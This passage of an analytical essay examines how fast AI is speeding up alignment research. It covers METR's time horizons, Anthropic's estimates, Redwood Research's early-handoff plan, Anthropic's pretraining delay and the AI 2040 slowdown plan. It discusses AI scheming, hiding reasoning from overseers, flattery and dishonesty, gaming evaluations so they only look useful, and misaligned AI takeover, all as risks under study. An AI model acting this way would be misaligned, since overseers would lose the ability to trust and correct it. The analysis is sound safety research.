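Anthropic picked moments when its researchers had gone wrong, so this result doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. In 127 other cases where the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If both figures apply to Mythos Preview, it would beat the researcher overall only if more than two thirds of the researcher's decisions were poor. Still, an assistant that catches some of a researcher's mistakes could be very useful long before it can replace the researcher.

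### Time horizons

METR's time horizon is the length of software task that an AI completes successfully half the time. It was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. METR put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the limit of what its tests could measure. The horizon has recently been doubling about every four months. If that pace continued after April, the horizon would have reached at least 64 hours, or about eight working days, by December.

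The growth trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In its January version, METR (2026) had measured how long people took on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with different ways of handling such uncertainty, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent. But if METR's human times were systematically wrong by as much as individual people's times differ, the horizons could be 2.3 times too high or too low. The 64-hour horizon could then be anywhere from 28 to 147 hours.

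Doublings may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons may have required less progress than it seemed to.

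In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. Models continued to improve exponentially at some skills, but remained weaker at judgement tasks than at programming.

### How fast Anthropic is progressing

All these figures can rise without AI improving any faster. In April 2026, Anthropic said AI was still well short of doubling the overall pace of its progress. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and calling a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's indicators.

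METR then spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining the question inside Anthropic. Its staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, which is the figure the AI Futures Project relied on. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks.

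Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate is based on the models' scores on Anthropic's capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

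METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the extra 0.9. That puts the speed-up from AI alone at 1.7, which matches the figure Lifland and colleagues calculated and is still less than a doubling. METR measured the effect of everything that changed, while Anthropic's August statement estimated only the effect of AI, so the two are compatible.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

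Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### How fourfold output can mean less than twofold progress

Anthropic's staff said in March that AI had raised their output fourfold. In August, the company said its research was moving less than twice as fast. Both can be true, because staff who produce four times as much still have to test their ideas on the same number of chips.

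A simple formula captures this:

*rate of progress = labour^0.4 × computing power^0.6*

Labour and computing power are measured as multiples of their earlier amounts, so if only labour changes, the computing power term is 1. Four times as much labour then gives 4^0.4, or about 1.7, times the progress. This happens to match the speed-up that METR's estimates imply.

The match is weak evidence for the formula, because nobody knows the correct exponent for labour. Kwa cites an estimate of 0.55 by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. With that exponent, fourfold output would give 2.1 times the progress, and Anthropic's two statements would be inconsistent unless the poll's respondents were too optimistic. Output may also have grown further between March and August, in which case labour might matter even less than the formula implies.

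How much research fits into the window depends heavily on the exponent. In the table below, an exponent of 0.8 represents research that needs few chips. The last column uses the twentyfold speed-up from the earlier field-year calculations.

| Exponent for labour | Progress with 4 times the labour | Labour needed to double progress | Labour needed for 20 times the progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.7 times | 5.7 times | 1,800 times |
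| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 3.5 times | 230 times |
| 0.8 | 3.0 times | 2.4 times | 42 times |

The larger figures are especially uncertain. The formula has no upper limit, but in practice a chip shortage could worsen as labour grows, as it does in Forethought's model.

Kwa also points out that Anthropic's doubling threshold counts only the progress due to AI, while the company is also getting more chips. Computing power is tripling every year, which by itself would make research about 1.6 times as fast each year with Greenblatt's exponents. If computing power grew eightfold while researchers' output rose 3.5-fold, AI's own contribution would only have reached a doubling, but progress would be about five times as fast. A warning based only on AI's contribution could therefore come very late. METR doesn't think that faster growth in computing power explains the acceleration it found in 2026, but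 even steady growth brings the closing threshold nearer.

### What we know about alignment researchers

There is little data on alignment researchers specifically. Anthropic's poll covered research staff in general, and OpenAI's September report didn't separate alignment from other research. The closest data come from METR's survey, which included METR's own employees. They study whether AI systems are dangerous, which is a kind of safety research but isn't typical of alignment research as a whole. They reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group METR looked at.

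METR offers several explanations for its staff's lower estimates. Its staff know about the 2025 trial, so they may have given more realistic answers than other people, or they may have corrected too far. Their work may also offer fewer opportunities to switch to tasks where AI is especially useful. We can't tell from the survey which explanation is right, though METR leans weakly towards its staff having been more realistic. If they were, most other people's estimates are too high. But if the difference lies in the work, safety research is already benefiting less from AI than other technical work.

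METR's November tests provide more direct evidence. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Conceptual alignment research needs both skills, and the results fit Africa's view that formalization is the main bottleneck.

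Alignment researchers also differ from other machine-learning researchers in how much they program and how many chips they need. Kwa's formula for output and the formula for progress can be combined to show why this matters:

*rate of progress = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding × exponent for labour)*

The table assumes an eightfold increase in code. The shares and exponents are invented.

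| Type of research | Share of time spent coding | Exponent for labour | Rate of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 50% | 0.4 | 1.5 times |
| Experimental alignment research | 50% | 0.6 | 1.9 times |
| Conceptual alignment research | 10% | 0.9 | 1.2 times |

In this example, experimental alignment research speeds up most, because it involves as much programming as capabilities research but needs fewer chips. Conceptual research hardly speeds up at all, because needing almost no chips helps little if AI can't do most of the work. The formula only counts help with programming, so the numbers would change quickly if AI became good at conceptual reasoning.

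Money may widen the gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that top researchers at OpenAI use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, more than Anthropic's nine agents cost in the whole April experiment. Most alignment researchers at universities and non-profits can't spend nearly that much, and they have to wait for companies to release their best models. The average uplift across the whole field could therefore be much lower than the uplift of an alignment team inside a leading company.

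### Which measures would give a useful warning

The alignment tasks that AI completes unaided would probably give the earliest useful warning that the window is opening, as long as they include choosing what to measure. The share of code that AI writes rose earlier, but it is already close to its maximum and provides almost no information about conceptual work. Surveys of researchers' output are too unreliable to detect a small change. If the window is short, much of it may have passed by the time the whole field is clearly progressing faster.

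METR's test of how well models design evaluations is a good candidate for an early sign, because their success rate is currently zero. If researchers began to use even one in ten of the AI-designed evaluations, that would suggest AI was starting to help with one of the slowest parts of alignment research. However, models might learn to design evaluations that only look useful. METR could guard against this by checking later whether the evaluations had revealed anything that its existing tests missed.

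Anthropic's test of the next research step could be the second indicator. The important figure is the 20 per cent score on moments when the researcher had chosen well, not the better-known 64 per cent. An AI that matched top researchers would suggest steps as good as their strong ones, so its score on those moments should approach 50 per cent. Anthropic would need to repeat the test on alignment projects, preferably with human judges.

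The best early sign that capabilities research is pulling ahead of alignment research would be a gap in AI uplift between the two at the same company, measured the same way. A rising capability index shows only that AI is improving faster, and alignment research could be speeding up just as much. Anthropic's estimate of how much work Claude leads would be a good measure. Suppose Claude led 50 per cent of capabilities work but only 20 per cent of alignment work. If people's time were the only limit, capabilities research would run at twice its old speed and alignment research at 1.25 times. Each year, capabilities research would pull ahead by nine months of work at the old speed.

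Anthropic's capability index could then confirm whether the gap was having an effect. The index is harder to distort than staff opinions, but it is slow. Even with a year of data, METR's estimate ranged from 1.5 to 2.8. The index also depends on access to unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had barely accelerated, apart from a jump with Mythos. Experts who followed the subject closely also underestimated the speed-up. Greenblatt, for example, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

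Companies could publish the comparison without much extra work. OpenAI already sorts its agents' work into six phases, from deciding what to research to communicating the results. It would only have to also record whether each project was about alignment or capabilities.

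## Redwood's early handoff plan: working within a lead of months

In February 2026, Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Julian Stastny, proposed a plan for a company with very little time. The company should stop making its AI more capable soon after the AI becomes good enough to run safety research, spend most of its remaining time making the AI trustworthy, and then put the AI in charge.

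This handoff would be nearly complete. The AIs would build and align their own successors, deal with dangers from outside the company and make most strategic decisions. People could still correct the AIs or shut them down, and would keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. Redwood Research says a rushed handoff poses huge risks, and it would much rather have more time.

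### Lead time as the length of the window

If a leading developer stops improving its AI near the threshold where the window opens, the window lasts until a less careful rival catches up, roughly the length of the developer's lead.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sorts possible futures in a similar way. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company has only its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company gets a little computing power but not much support.

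Early handoff is mainly a plan for the third case. Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen later wrote a roadmap for it that assumes a lead of 1 to 12 months. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, they also assume that the company's leaders would accept large sacrifices, including a pause of several months, to reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The pause would use up most of the lead, leaving the rest to the AIs. Even then, Greenblatt and Larsen consider a takeover by misaligned AI "arguably the most likely outcome".

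### Why hand over to a weaker AI?

The AI would need to be somewhat more capable than AI 2027's superhuman AI researcher, so the handoff would come a little after the window opens. Redwood Research wants the AI to be no more capable than necessary, mainly because it expects more capable AIs to be more likely to scheme. People also find the work of more capable AIs harder to judge, which makes it harder to train those AIs to work honestly on fuzzy tasks. A weaker AI has fewer ways to seize power if the company has misjudged it, and does less damage if somebody steals it.

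The claim about scheming is plausible, but nobody has established it. More capable models might be easier to align if they learn from fewer examples, because people could prepare each example more carefully. A more capable schemer would still be harder to catch.

Redwood Research argues that a more capable AI's greater speed is a weak reason to delay the handoff, because people need at least a few months to prepare for it anyway. Suppose preparation takes three months, and an AI that works 20 times as fast as people then needs one month to make the situation safe. An AI that works 500 times as fast would need little more than a day, but that would only shorten the whole process from four months to about three. The slower AI could also decide, after the handoff, whether to build a faster successor.

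A more serious problem is that an AI fit for handoff might already be extremely powerful. Top researchers can learn a new subject from very little data. An AI that learned equally efficiently could study far more material than a person could in a lifetime, and might soon outperform people at almost everything. Redwood Research guesses that handoff doesn't require such efficient learning, but isn't confident. If handoff does require it, the thresholds that open and close the window may be too close together for the plan to work.

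### The cost of staying trustworthy

The AIs would have to keep improving after the handoff, because rivals would be improving too. Each generation would therefore have to build a more capable successor that people could still trust. Redwood Research hopes that AIs with good enough motives and judgement would notice their own flaws and build successors with fewer of them, so the first generation wouldn't have to be perfect. Redwood is fairly confident that this process is possible, but doesn't know how good the first AIs must be to start it.

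This work uses effort that could otherwise go into making the AIs more capable. Redwood Research calls this effort the "deference-goodness tax" and measures it as a fraction of the effort spent on capabilities. The tax could be close to zero if somebody finds an alignment method that keeps working as AI improves, or it could be 1,000 per cent, meaning ten times as much work on trust as on capabilities. Redwood expects the tax to fall over time, because this work depends more on thinking than on chips, and AI makes thinking more plentiful.

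The tax determines how much lead time the AIs need. If the leader and its rival have equal resources, and the rival pays no tax, then:

*lead time needed = tax × time that the capabilities research alone would take*

AI 2027 forecast about nine months between the superhuman AI researcher and artificial superintelligence. If the AIs have to advance all the way to superintelligence, a tax of 10 per cent requires a lead of just under a month, a tax of 100 per cent requires nine months, and a tax of 1,000 per cent requires seven and a half years. A lead of 1 to 12 months would be enough for taxes of roughly 11 to 133 per cent.

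The AIs could also gain more time as they worked. They might negotiate with the rival, persuade governments to slow everyone down, or give the rival better safety methods. They would then need only a lead long enough to last until the next extension.

### A 90 per cent chance, after a good start

If the handoff starts well, Redwood Research puts the AIs' chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month, at ">90%?" (the question mark is Redwood's). By the formula above, one month covers a tax of only 11 per cent, so the estimate seems to require a low tax, AIs good at buying time, or a safe stopping point well before superintelligence. Nobody has tested any of these with AIs capable enough for handoff.

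The condition of a good start also matters more than the estimate. It requires that the first AIs aren't scheming and have good enough motives, skills and judgement. If the chance of that were 40 per cent, and a bad start always led to failure, the plan would succeed 36 per cent of the time. So Greenblatt can be optimistic about what follows a good handoff and still think that a takeover is arguably the most likely outcome.

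To find out whether the AIs are ready for the handoff, people have to test them on work that is hard to check. Redwood Research suggests testing them in fields that experts already understand, such as string theory, while keeping the known answers out of their training data. Researchers could also see whether the AIs rediscover unpublished work by MIRI or the Center on Long-Term Risk.

The tests could be long. If the AIs will work for five months after the handoff at 50 times human speed, a one-month trial would let each copy do about four years of human work. But if a test project depends on difficult conceptual arguments, people might need years to check it. Redwood Research expects the testing to be "a huge mess" if it has to happen within a few months, and much easier with a few years.

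A company therefore has to divide its lead between human preparation and work by the AIs. If the AIs can deal with outside dangers very quickly, people should use most of the lead to prepare. With a six-month lead, that might mean five months of preparation and one month for the AIs. The company would have to guess how to divide it, because it wouldn't know how quickly the AIs could work until after the handoff.

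### Decades of research in three months

Supporters of early handoff think it would be too slow to have people check the AIs' research, though that would seem safer. In their rough calculation, they suppose that a rival is three months from a software intelligence explosion, and that dealing with it safely requires conceptual research that would take people 25 to 125 years. To finish in time, the AIs would have to work 100 to 500 times as fast as people.

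In the calculation, this speed is the product of three factors. Each AI copy thinks 50 times as fast as a person. Going from 1,000 people to 100,000 copies multiplies output by another 10 to 20, and working around the clock triples it again. The total speed-up is 1,500 to 3,000 times, well above what the AIs need.

The multipliers look smaller on closer inspection. Redwood Research uses speedups of 20, 30 and 50 times in different examples, and the 50 may already include the longer hours, as it did in the imaginary company with 200,000 AI workers. Under the harsh penalty for large teams used earlier, 100 times as many workers would produce only about 6.3 times as much. The table applies these corrections one after another, starting from the lower end of the original range.

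| Assumptions | Total speed-up | Time to do 25 years of work | Time to do 125 years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original multipliers (50 × 10 × 3) | 1,500 | 6 days | 1 month |
| Longer hours already counted (50 × 10) | 500 | 18 days | 3 months |
| Harsher penalty for large teams (50 × 6.3) | 315 | 29 days | 4.8 months |
| Slower copies (20 × 6.3) | 126 | 2.4 months | 12 months |

The AIs can do 25 years of work within three months in every row, but 125 years only in the first two. Extra copies also can't speed up a single line of thought, so one that would take a person 25 years would take an AI six months at 50 times human speed, or two months if the longer hours really add another factor of three.

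Bad judgement could slow the AIs further. Redwood Research thinks the judgement of any of several thoughtful experts would be good enough, and gives Kaplan, Kokotajlo and Soares as examples even though they disagree with one another about AI safety. It accepts that mistakes on disputed questions might make progress five times slower. In the second row of the table, that would increase the time needed for 25 years of work from 18 days to three months.

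The figure of 25 to 125 years is a weaker part of the calculation than the multipliers, because nobody has derived it from a list of problems to solve. The whole case depends on this figure. Tools that help people check AI research might allow a tenfold speed-up, but probably not a hundredfold one. If tenfold were enough, people could keep checking the research and wouldn't need to hand over control.

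The amount of time available matters just as much. With a one-year lead, the same research requires a speed-up of 25 to 125 times. Plan A allows ten years, which lowers the required speed-up to 2.5 to 12.5 times, and people could probably supervise most of the research at that pace. The calculation is a good argument for a near-complete handoff only if the company can't get more time.

### How delay can make the problem worse

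A company that waits too long to hand off research to an AI can run out of time. Suppose it has a six-month lead and needs 25 years' worth of research from an AI that works 100 times as fast as people. The research would take three months, which leaves three months for testing.

1. Testing takes a month longer than planned. The AI now has two months, so it would have to work 150 times as fast as people.
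2. The company spends one of those months training a more capable model that can work at that speed.
3. Only one month is left when the new model is ready, so it would have to work 300 times as fast.

Each attempt to catch up uses more of the lead, so the company then has to move faster. The new model is also more likely to scheme, if Redwood is right, and the company has less time to test it.

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* suggests that companies may easily make this mistake. Greenblatt and Larsen expect them to make their models more capable too quickly and hand over too late, because they want to keep people involved. Companies might never decide on a handoff at all, and people would become too slow to follow what the AIs were doing. Redwood Research adds that handing control to an AI sounds more frightening than training a more capable one, even when the more capable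 one is more dangerous.

But if the AI turns out to be scheming, handing over after one month is worse than after six, because in the other five months governments might have intervened, the companies might have reached an agreement, or the rival might have run into trouble. The trap also depends on the lead being fixed. A company that has fallen behind schedule may do better to ask a government for help than to train another model.

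Handoff won't help much if the company ignores the AIs' advice. Redwood Research imagines leaders who might prefer a 90 per cent chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30 per cent risk of takeover, to a 20 per cent chance with no risk of takeover. A trustworthy AI would presumably tell them to slow down, but they might instruct it to go as fast as possible.

### Teaching AI to reason about concepts sooner

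A company could also try to make a weaker AI ready for handoff. Redwood Research wants AI to be able to automate safety work sooner, relative to when it reaches more dangerous capabilities. Redwood thinks the most likely bottlenecks are conceptual reasoning and good judgement on questions where feedback is poor.

Suppose a company with a six-month lead would normally have to spend four months building larger models before one reasoned well enough. That would leave two months for testing and for the AIs' own work. If special training could teach the necessary skills in one month, the company would have five months left. It could also hand over to a weaker AI, so the window would in effect open at a lower level of general capability.

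Companies may not do this on their own. Like Carlsmith, Redwood Research expects commercial demand for hard-to-check work to solve some of the problem, but doubts this will be enough. Companies can't quickly see whether an AI would make wise decisions over the equivalent of ten years.

The proposed training methods are fairly ordinary. Developers could train AIs on forecasting or on games where players must act without a reliable model of the situation. These tasks require judgement but eventually produce a score. Developers could also collect much more data from experts and look for other kinds of training that happen to improve conceptual reasoning. Redwood has already started on this. MATS's *Caspar Oesterheld (Redwood, conceptual reasoning capabilities)* describes research placements where much of the work is building datasets or testing whether new training ideas improve the scores.

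### Would this speed up dangerous AI as well?

Critics object that an AI that judges evidence badly and struggles with questions that lack clear answers is also a poor capabilities researcher. If special training fixed these weaknesses, it would probably speed up both capabilities and alignment research.

There is a precedent for this in the finding that language models solved problems better when told to think step by step. The prompt seemed like a harmless way to get more careful answers, but it worked on many kinds of task and helped inspire the training of today's reasoning models. Critics also see a tension in the case for the proposal. Its supporters think outsiders can make real progress on conceptual reasoning because companies have neglected it, yet some supporters doubt that outsiders could speed up AI development in general.

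Redwood Research accepts that some general acceleration may be unavoidable, so it mostly advises against trying to make AI more useful in general and prefers work on narrower skills such as philosophy. The proposal lengthens the window only if it brings handoff forward by more than it brings forward the rival's dangerous AI. For example, making an AI ready for handoff three months sooner would lengthen the window by two months if the rival's dangerous AI came one month sooner, but shorten it by one month if that AI came four months sooner. Rivals could also use a published benchmark to improve their own models. Cooper and colleagues ask researchers to apply for access to their main conceptual dataset, which may reduce this risk a little.

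If the window gets longer but all the dates move closer, people have less time for work that AI can't speed up much, such as campaigning for a pause or raising money for a new research group.

The critics' second objection is that trust is a tighter limit than skill. They expect AI to become good at conceptual reasoning as it improves generally, but see no reliable way yet to prevent even familiar problems such as flattery and dishonesty. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that an AI has the necessary skills in time and a 30 per cent chance that people can rightly trust it. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 24 per cent. Guaranteeing the skills would raise this to 30 per cent, while increasing the chance of justified trust to 50 per cent would raise it to 40 per cent. With these invented numbers, research on trust would help more, and critics think it also does less to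 speed up AI.

AIs may not develop these skills by default, though. In the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, one of the plan's authors agreed that making AIs philosophically competent might be very difficult and might not happen on its own. Trust also depends partly on skill, because people can't rely on an honest AI that keeps misjudging how safe its successor is.

Better conceptual reasoning could make scheming more likely too. Some AIs may have bad goals without noticing that these conflict with what people want, and an AI that reflects more carefully might notice. Supporters reply that a successful schemer also needs other skills, such as hiding its reasoning, and that these should improve less. They would therefore expect a small model with special training to be a less dangerous schemer than a large model that reasons equally well. One suggestion is to do the training early, while models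 still reveal much of their thinking in writing. That may not last long, since the AI Security Institute has found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

The proposal helps only if the company changes its plans. If special training lets it stop with a smaller model, it can use the time it saves for testing. If it still builds larger models until a fixed date, it ends up with an AI that is just as powerful and better at strategy, so the proposal would probably increase the danger.

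Redwood Research's view of the risks gives the second objection some support. It thinks that on the default path, slightly more of the danger comes from AIs with poor judgement, skills or motives than from scheming. But for a careful company with months of lead, which is the kind the plan is for, it thinks most of the remaining danger comes from scheming. Better conceptual reasoning would help such a company mainly by letting it hand over to a weaker AI.

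Researchers could settle part of the dispute by training a model on philosophy and forecasting, then measuring how much it improves at alignment research and at capabilities research. If it improved much more at alignment research, the critics' first objection would be weaker. Researchers would also have to check that other developers couldn't easily use the same method to train better capabilities researchers.

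## Anthropic's six-week delay and the AI 2040 plan: lengthening the window on purpose

People can also try to lengthen the window by slowing AI development. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two small steps to do this. The company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It would also try out a 14-day waiting period after training any model that advances the frontier, during which it would not use that model for research on making later models more capable. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

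If Anthropic's own models would be the first dangerous ones, delaying a training run postpones the danger. But it also postpones automated alignment research, which the same models would do, so the window may start and end later without getting longer. If a rival would build dangerous AI first, the delay could shorten the window, because it would hold back Anthropic's automated researchers but not the rival's system. The waiting period avoids part of this problem by letting alignment researchers use a new model from the first day, while capabilities researchers have to keep using the old one for two weeks.

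### How six weeks becomes two or three days

The AI Futures Project put both measures into its forecasting model. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

The effect is small because Anthropic delayed a training run but did not stop its research. Its researchers can keep improving their algorithms with existing models, and the January run can use whatever they discover in the meantime. They mainly lose the help that the new model would have given them. If it would have made their research 6 per cent faster, getting it six weeks late means they lose 6 per cent of 42 days, or about two and a half days of progress. If the speedup were 50 per cent, they would lose three weeks, so the estimate could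 be much too low if the next model is a big improvement.

Anthropic can also keep training its existing models. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that companies could already reach a superhuman AI researcher through post-training alone. They also warn of an "overhang" of algorithmic improvements that a company has discovered but not yet used. When the company resumes training, it can apply them all at once and quickly return close to its old path. They still favour limits on pretraining, because an overhang does harm only if the later speed-up outweighs the time gained earlier.

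Amodei considers six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead.

Both views could be right, because a company may release its next model six weeks later while its long-run progress slips by much less. But if the AI Futures Project's estimate is right, Anthropic has given up less of its lead than Amodei suggests, since it will recover most of the lost progress once the run begins. Anthropic would then lose little from the delay and could accept a longer one.

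One commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models and would have spent the six weeks on post-training anyway. Another noted that the delay was only one of several costly steps the company was taking. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that these include moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities teams to alignment projects. By the count used earlier, that is about a sixth as many people as worked full time on catastrophic AI risks in 2025. The employees will need time to learn the field, but the move could easily matter more than the delay, since it adds people to alignment research and takes them away from capabilities research.

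The 2-to-3-day estimate also leaves out what Anthropic does with the time. If six weeks of security work prevented a rival from stealing Anthropic's next model, the company could keep months of lead it would otherwise have lost.

### Waiting before using a new model

The 14-day rule has a larger effect in the same forecasting model, because it applies to every new frontier model and the delays add up. To estimate the effect, Lifland assumes that a company keeps the rule throughout takeoff. For the longer wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, Lifland also makes the generous assumption that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

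The two milestones in the table are the superhuman AI researcher, which roughly marks the start of the window, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. The figures in the last two columns are rough because they come from subtracting one median from another and assuming that alignment research runs at 20 times today's speed.

| Waiting period | Delay to the superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Extra time between them | Extra alignment research |
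|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 2 weeks | 0.8 field-years |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 1.5 to 3 months | 2.5 to 5 field-years |

The waiting period lengthens the window as well as postponing it. The delays grow because a company would train several new models during takeoff, each more useful for research than the last.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same takeoff model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, so the delay grows less than proportionally with the wait. Capabilities researchers keep using the best model they are allowed to, which is only slightly behind the newest one.

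Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, used simpler arithmetic to estimate that the 14-day rule would add 84 days. He assumed that there would be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and the point of no return, and that all progress would stop during each wait. He considers these assumptions optimistic, but still finds the offer hopelessly inadequate. He wants Anthropic to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

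Safety researchers could get quite a lot done in 14 days of first use. The April experiment with nine Claude agents took five days, so they could run nearly three like it in a row before capabilities researchers used the new model. However, the rule as Amodei worded it only forbids capabilities research during that time. It doesn't reserve any chips for safety research, and the head start would be of little use without them.

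Someone also has to decide which research counts as capabilities research. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) discusses a stricter version, in which companies could use only models at least nine months old for AI research. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt safety research, but would drop the exemption if companies could exploit it too easily. Without the exemption, the waiting period would still slow capabilities research, but alignment researchers would lose their head start.

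Waiting also leaves time to find out whether the new model is safe to use as a researcher. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a company use a new version of a model only for safety testing until a fixed number of days after registering it with an auditor. The wait might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems appear only when many agents work together or when one works for a long time. The company could keep training the model during the wait, because blocking that too would build up an overhang and tempt developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

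### A decade instead of a year

Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree about how much time alignment needs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei rejects a full stop as infeasible and undesirable, and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. In September he had argued that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, thinks alignment will take many years of slowdown, because he doubts that people are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligence, even with AI doing much of the research.

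No single country can safely provide that much time. In August, the AI Futures Project estimated that America led China by about four to eight months. If American companies stopped, it expected China to take about a year to catch up, because Chinese companies rely heavily on American models and algorithms. An international agreement could provide years, possibly decades.

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, proposes lengthening the window on purpose. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation, not a forecast, in which the United States and China agree to slow down and check each other's compliance. They hold AI near the level of top human experts for years, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

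Without AI, a field of today's size would do ten field-years of research in a decade, roughly two and a half times the total for 2018 to 2025. If people could use AI at about expert level for five of those years, and it made alignment research 20 times as fast, they would get 100 field-years of research in those five years. If people checked everything and this reduced the speed-up to threefold, they would get 15 field-years, about as much as in nine months at the twentyfold speed.

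The extra time would help most with work that can't be done in parallel. A three-month window fits four three-week experiments in a row, while ten years would fit more than 170. People would also have time to repeat surprising results and to discover that a popular theory was wrong. More time wouldn't necessarily settle every disagreement, since Yudkowsky and Christiano still disagreed after ten years.

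Plan A depends on each government being able to detect cheating. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes a deal that doesn't require trust, because the two countries would jointly control the supply of chips, know where the chips are and audit the data centres. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the plan assumes that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in data centres that countries could declare, and that secret projects would fall behind.

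Better algorithms could undermine this, because they reduce the number of chips a secret project needs. Plan A would make all AI research public, which removes much of the reward for discovering a better algorithm first but also gives every discovery to anyone with hidden chips. Critics of the plan worry that somebody will publish a method efficient enough to produce dangerous AI on modest hardware. That could close the window even if both governments kept the agreement.

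The agreement could also collapse. By then the world might have a huge stock of chips that nobody had been using to make AI more capable, and takeoff could be very fast if people started using them for that. The AI Futures Project therefore added a deterrent called "mutually assured compute destruction". If the deal collapsed after four years, researchers would still have had those four years to work, but they would have to finish the rest in an unusually short window.

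The scenario also depends on political assumptions. One reader of the announcement pointed out that leaders would have to accept by about 2028 that AI companies are racing towards superintelligence, and that AI policy is inseparable from relations with China. The reader also thought that an American government this alarmed might take over the AI companies, which the scenario leaves out.

The schedule now looks like the weakest part of Plan A. Its agreement takes full effect around 2030, which is sensible if superintelligence would otherwise arrive that year. But the same group now thinks AI may well outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028. If it does, the agreement would come two years too late to hold AI at that level. By 1 December, Lifland was recommending that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate.

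### Slow down now or later?

If people can slow AI development only for a limited time, they have to choose when. Carlsmith suggests doing so inside his sweet spot, before AI can disempower humanity. Suppose a developer can delay for 12 months in total. Delaying before the window opens gives human researchers one more field-year, while delaying inside it, with research running 20 times as fast, gives 20. If the developer waits until after the sweet spot, researchers have to work with systems that could take over.

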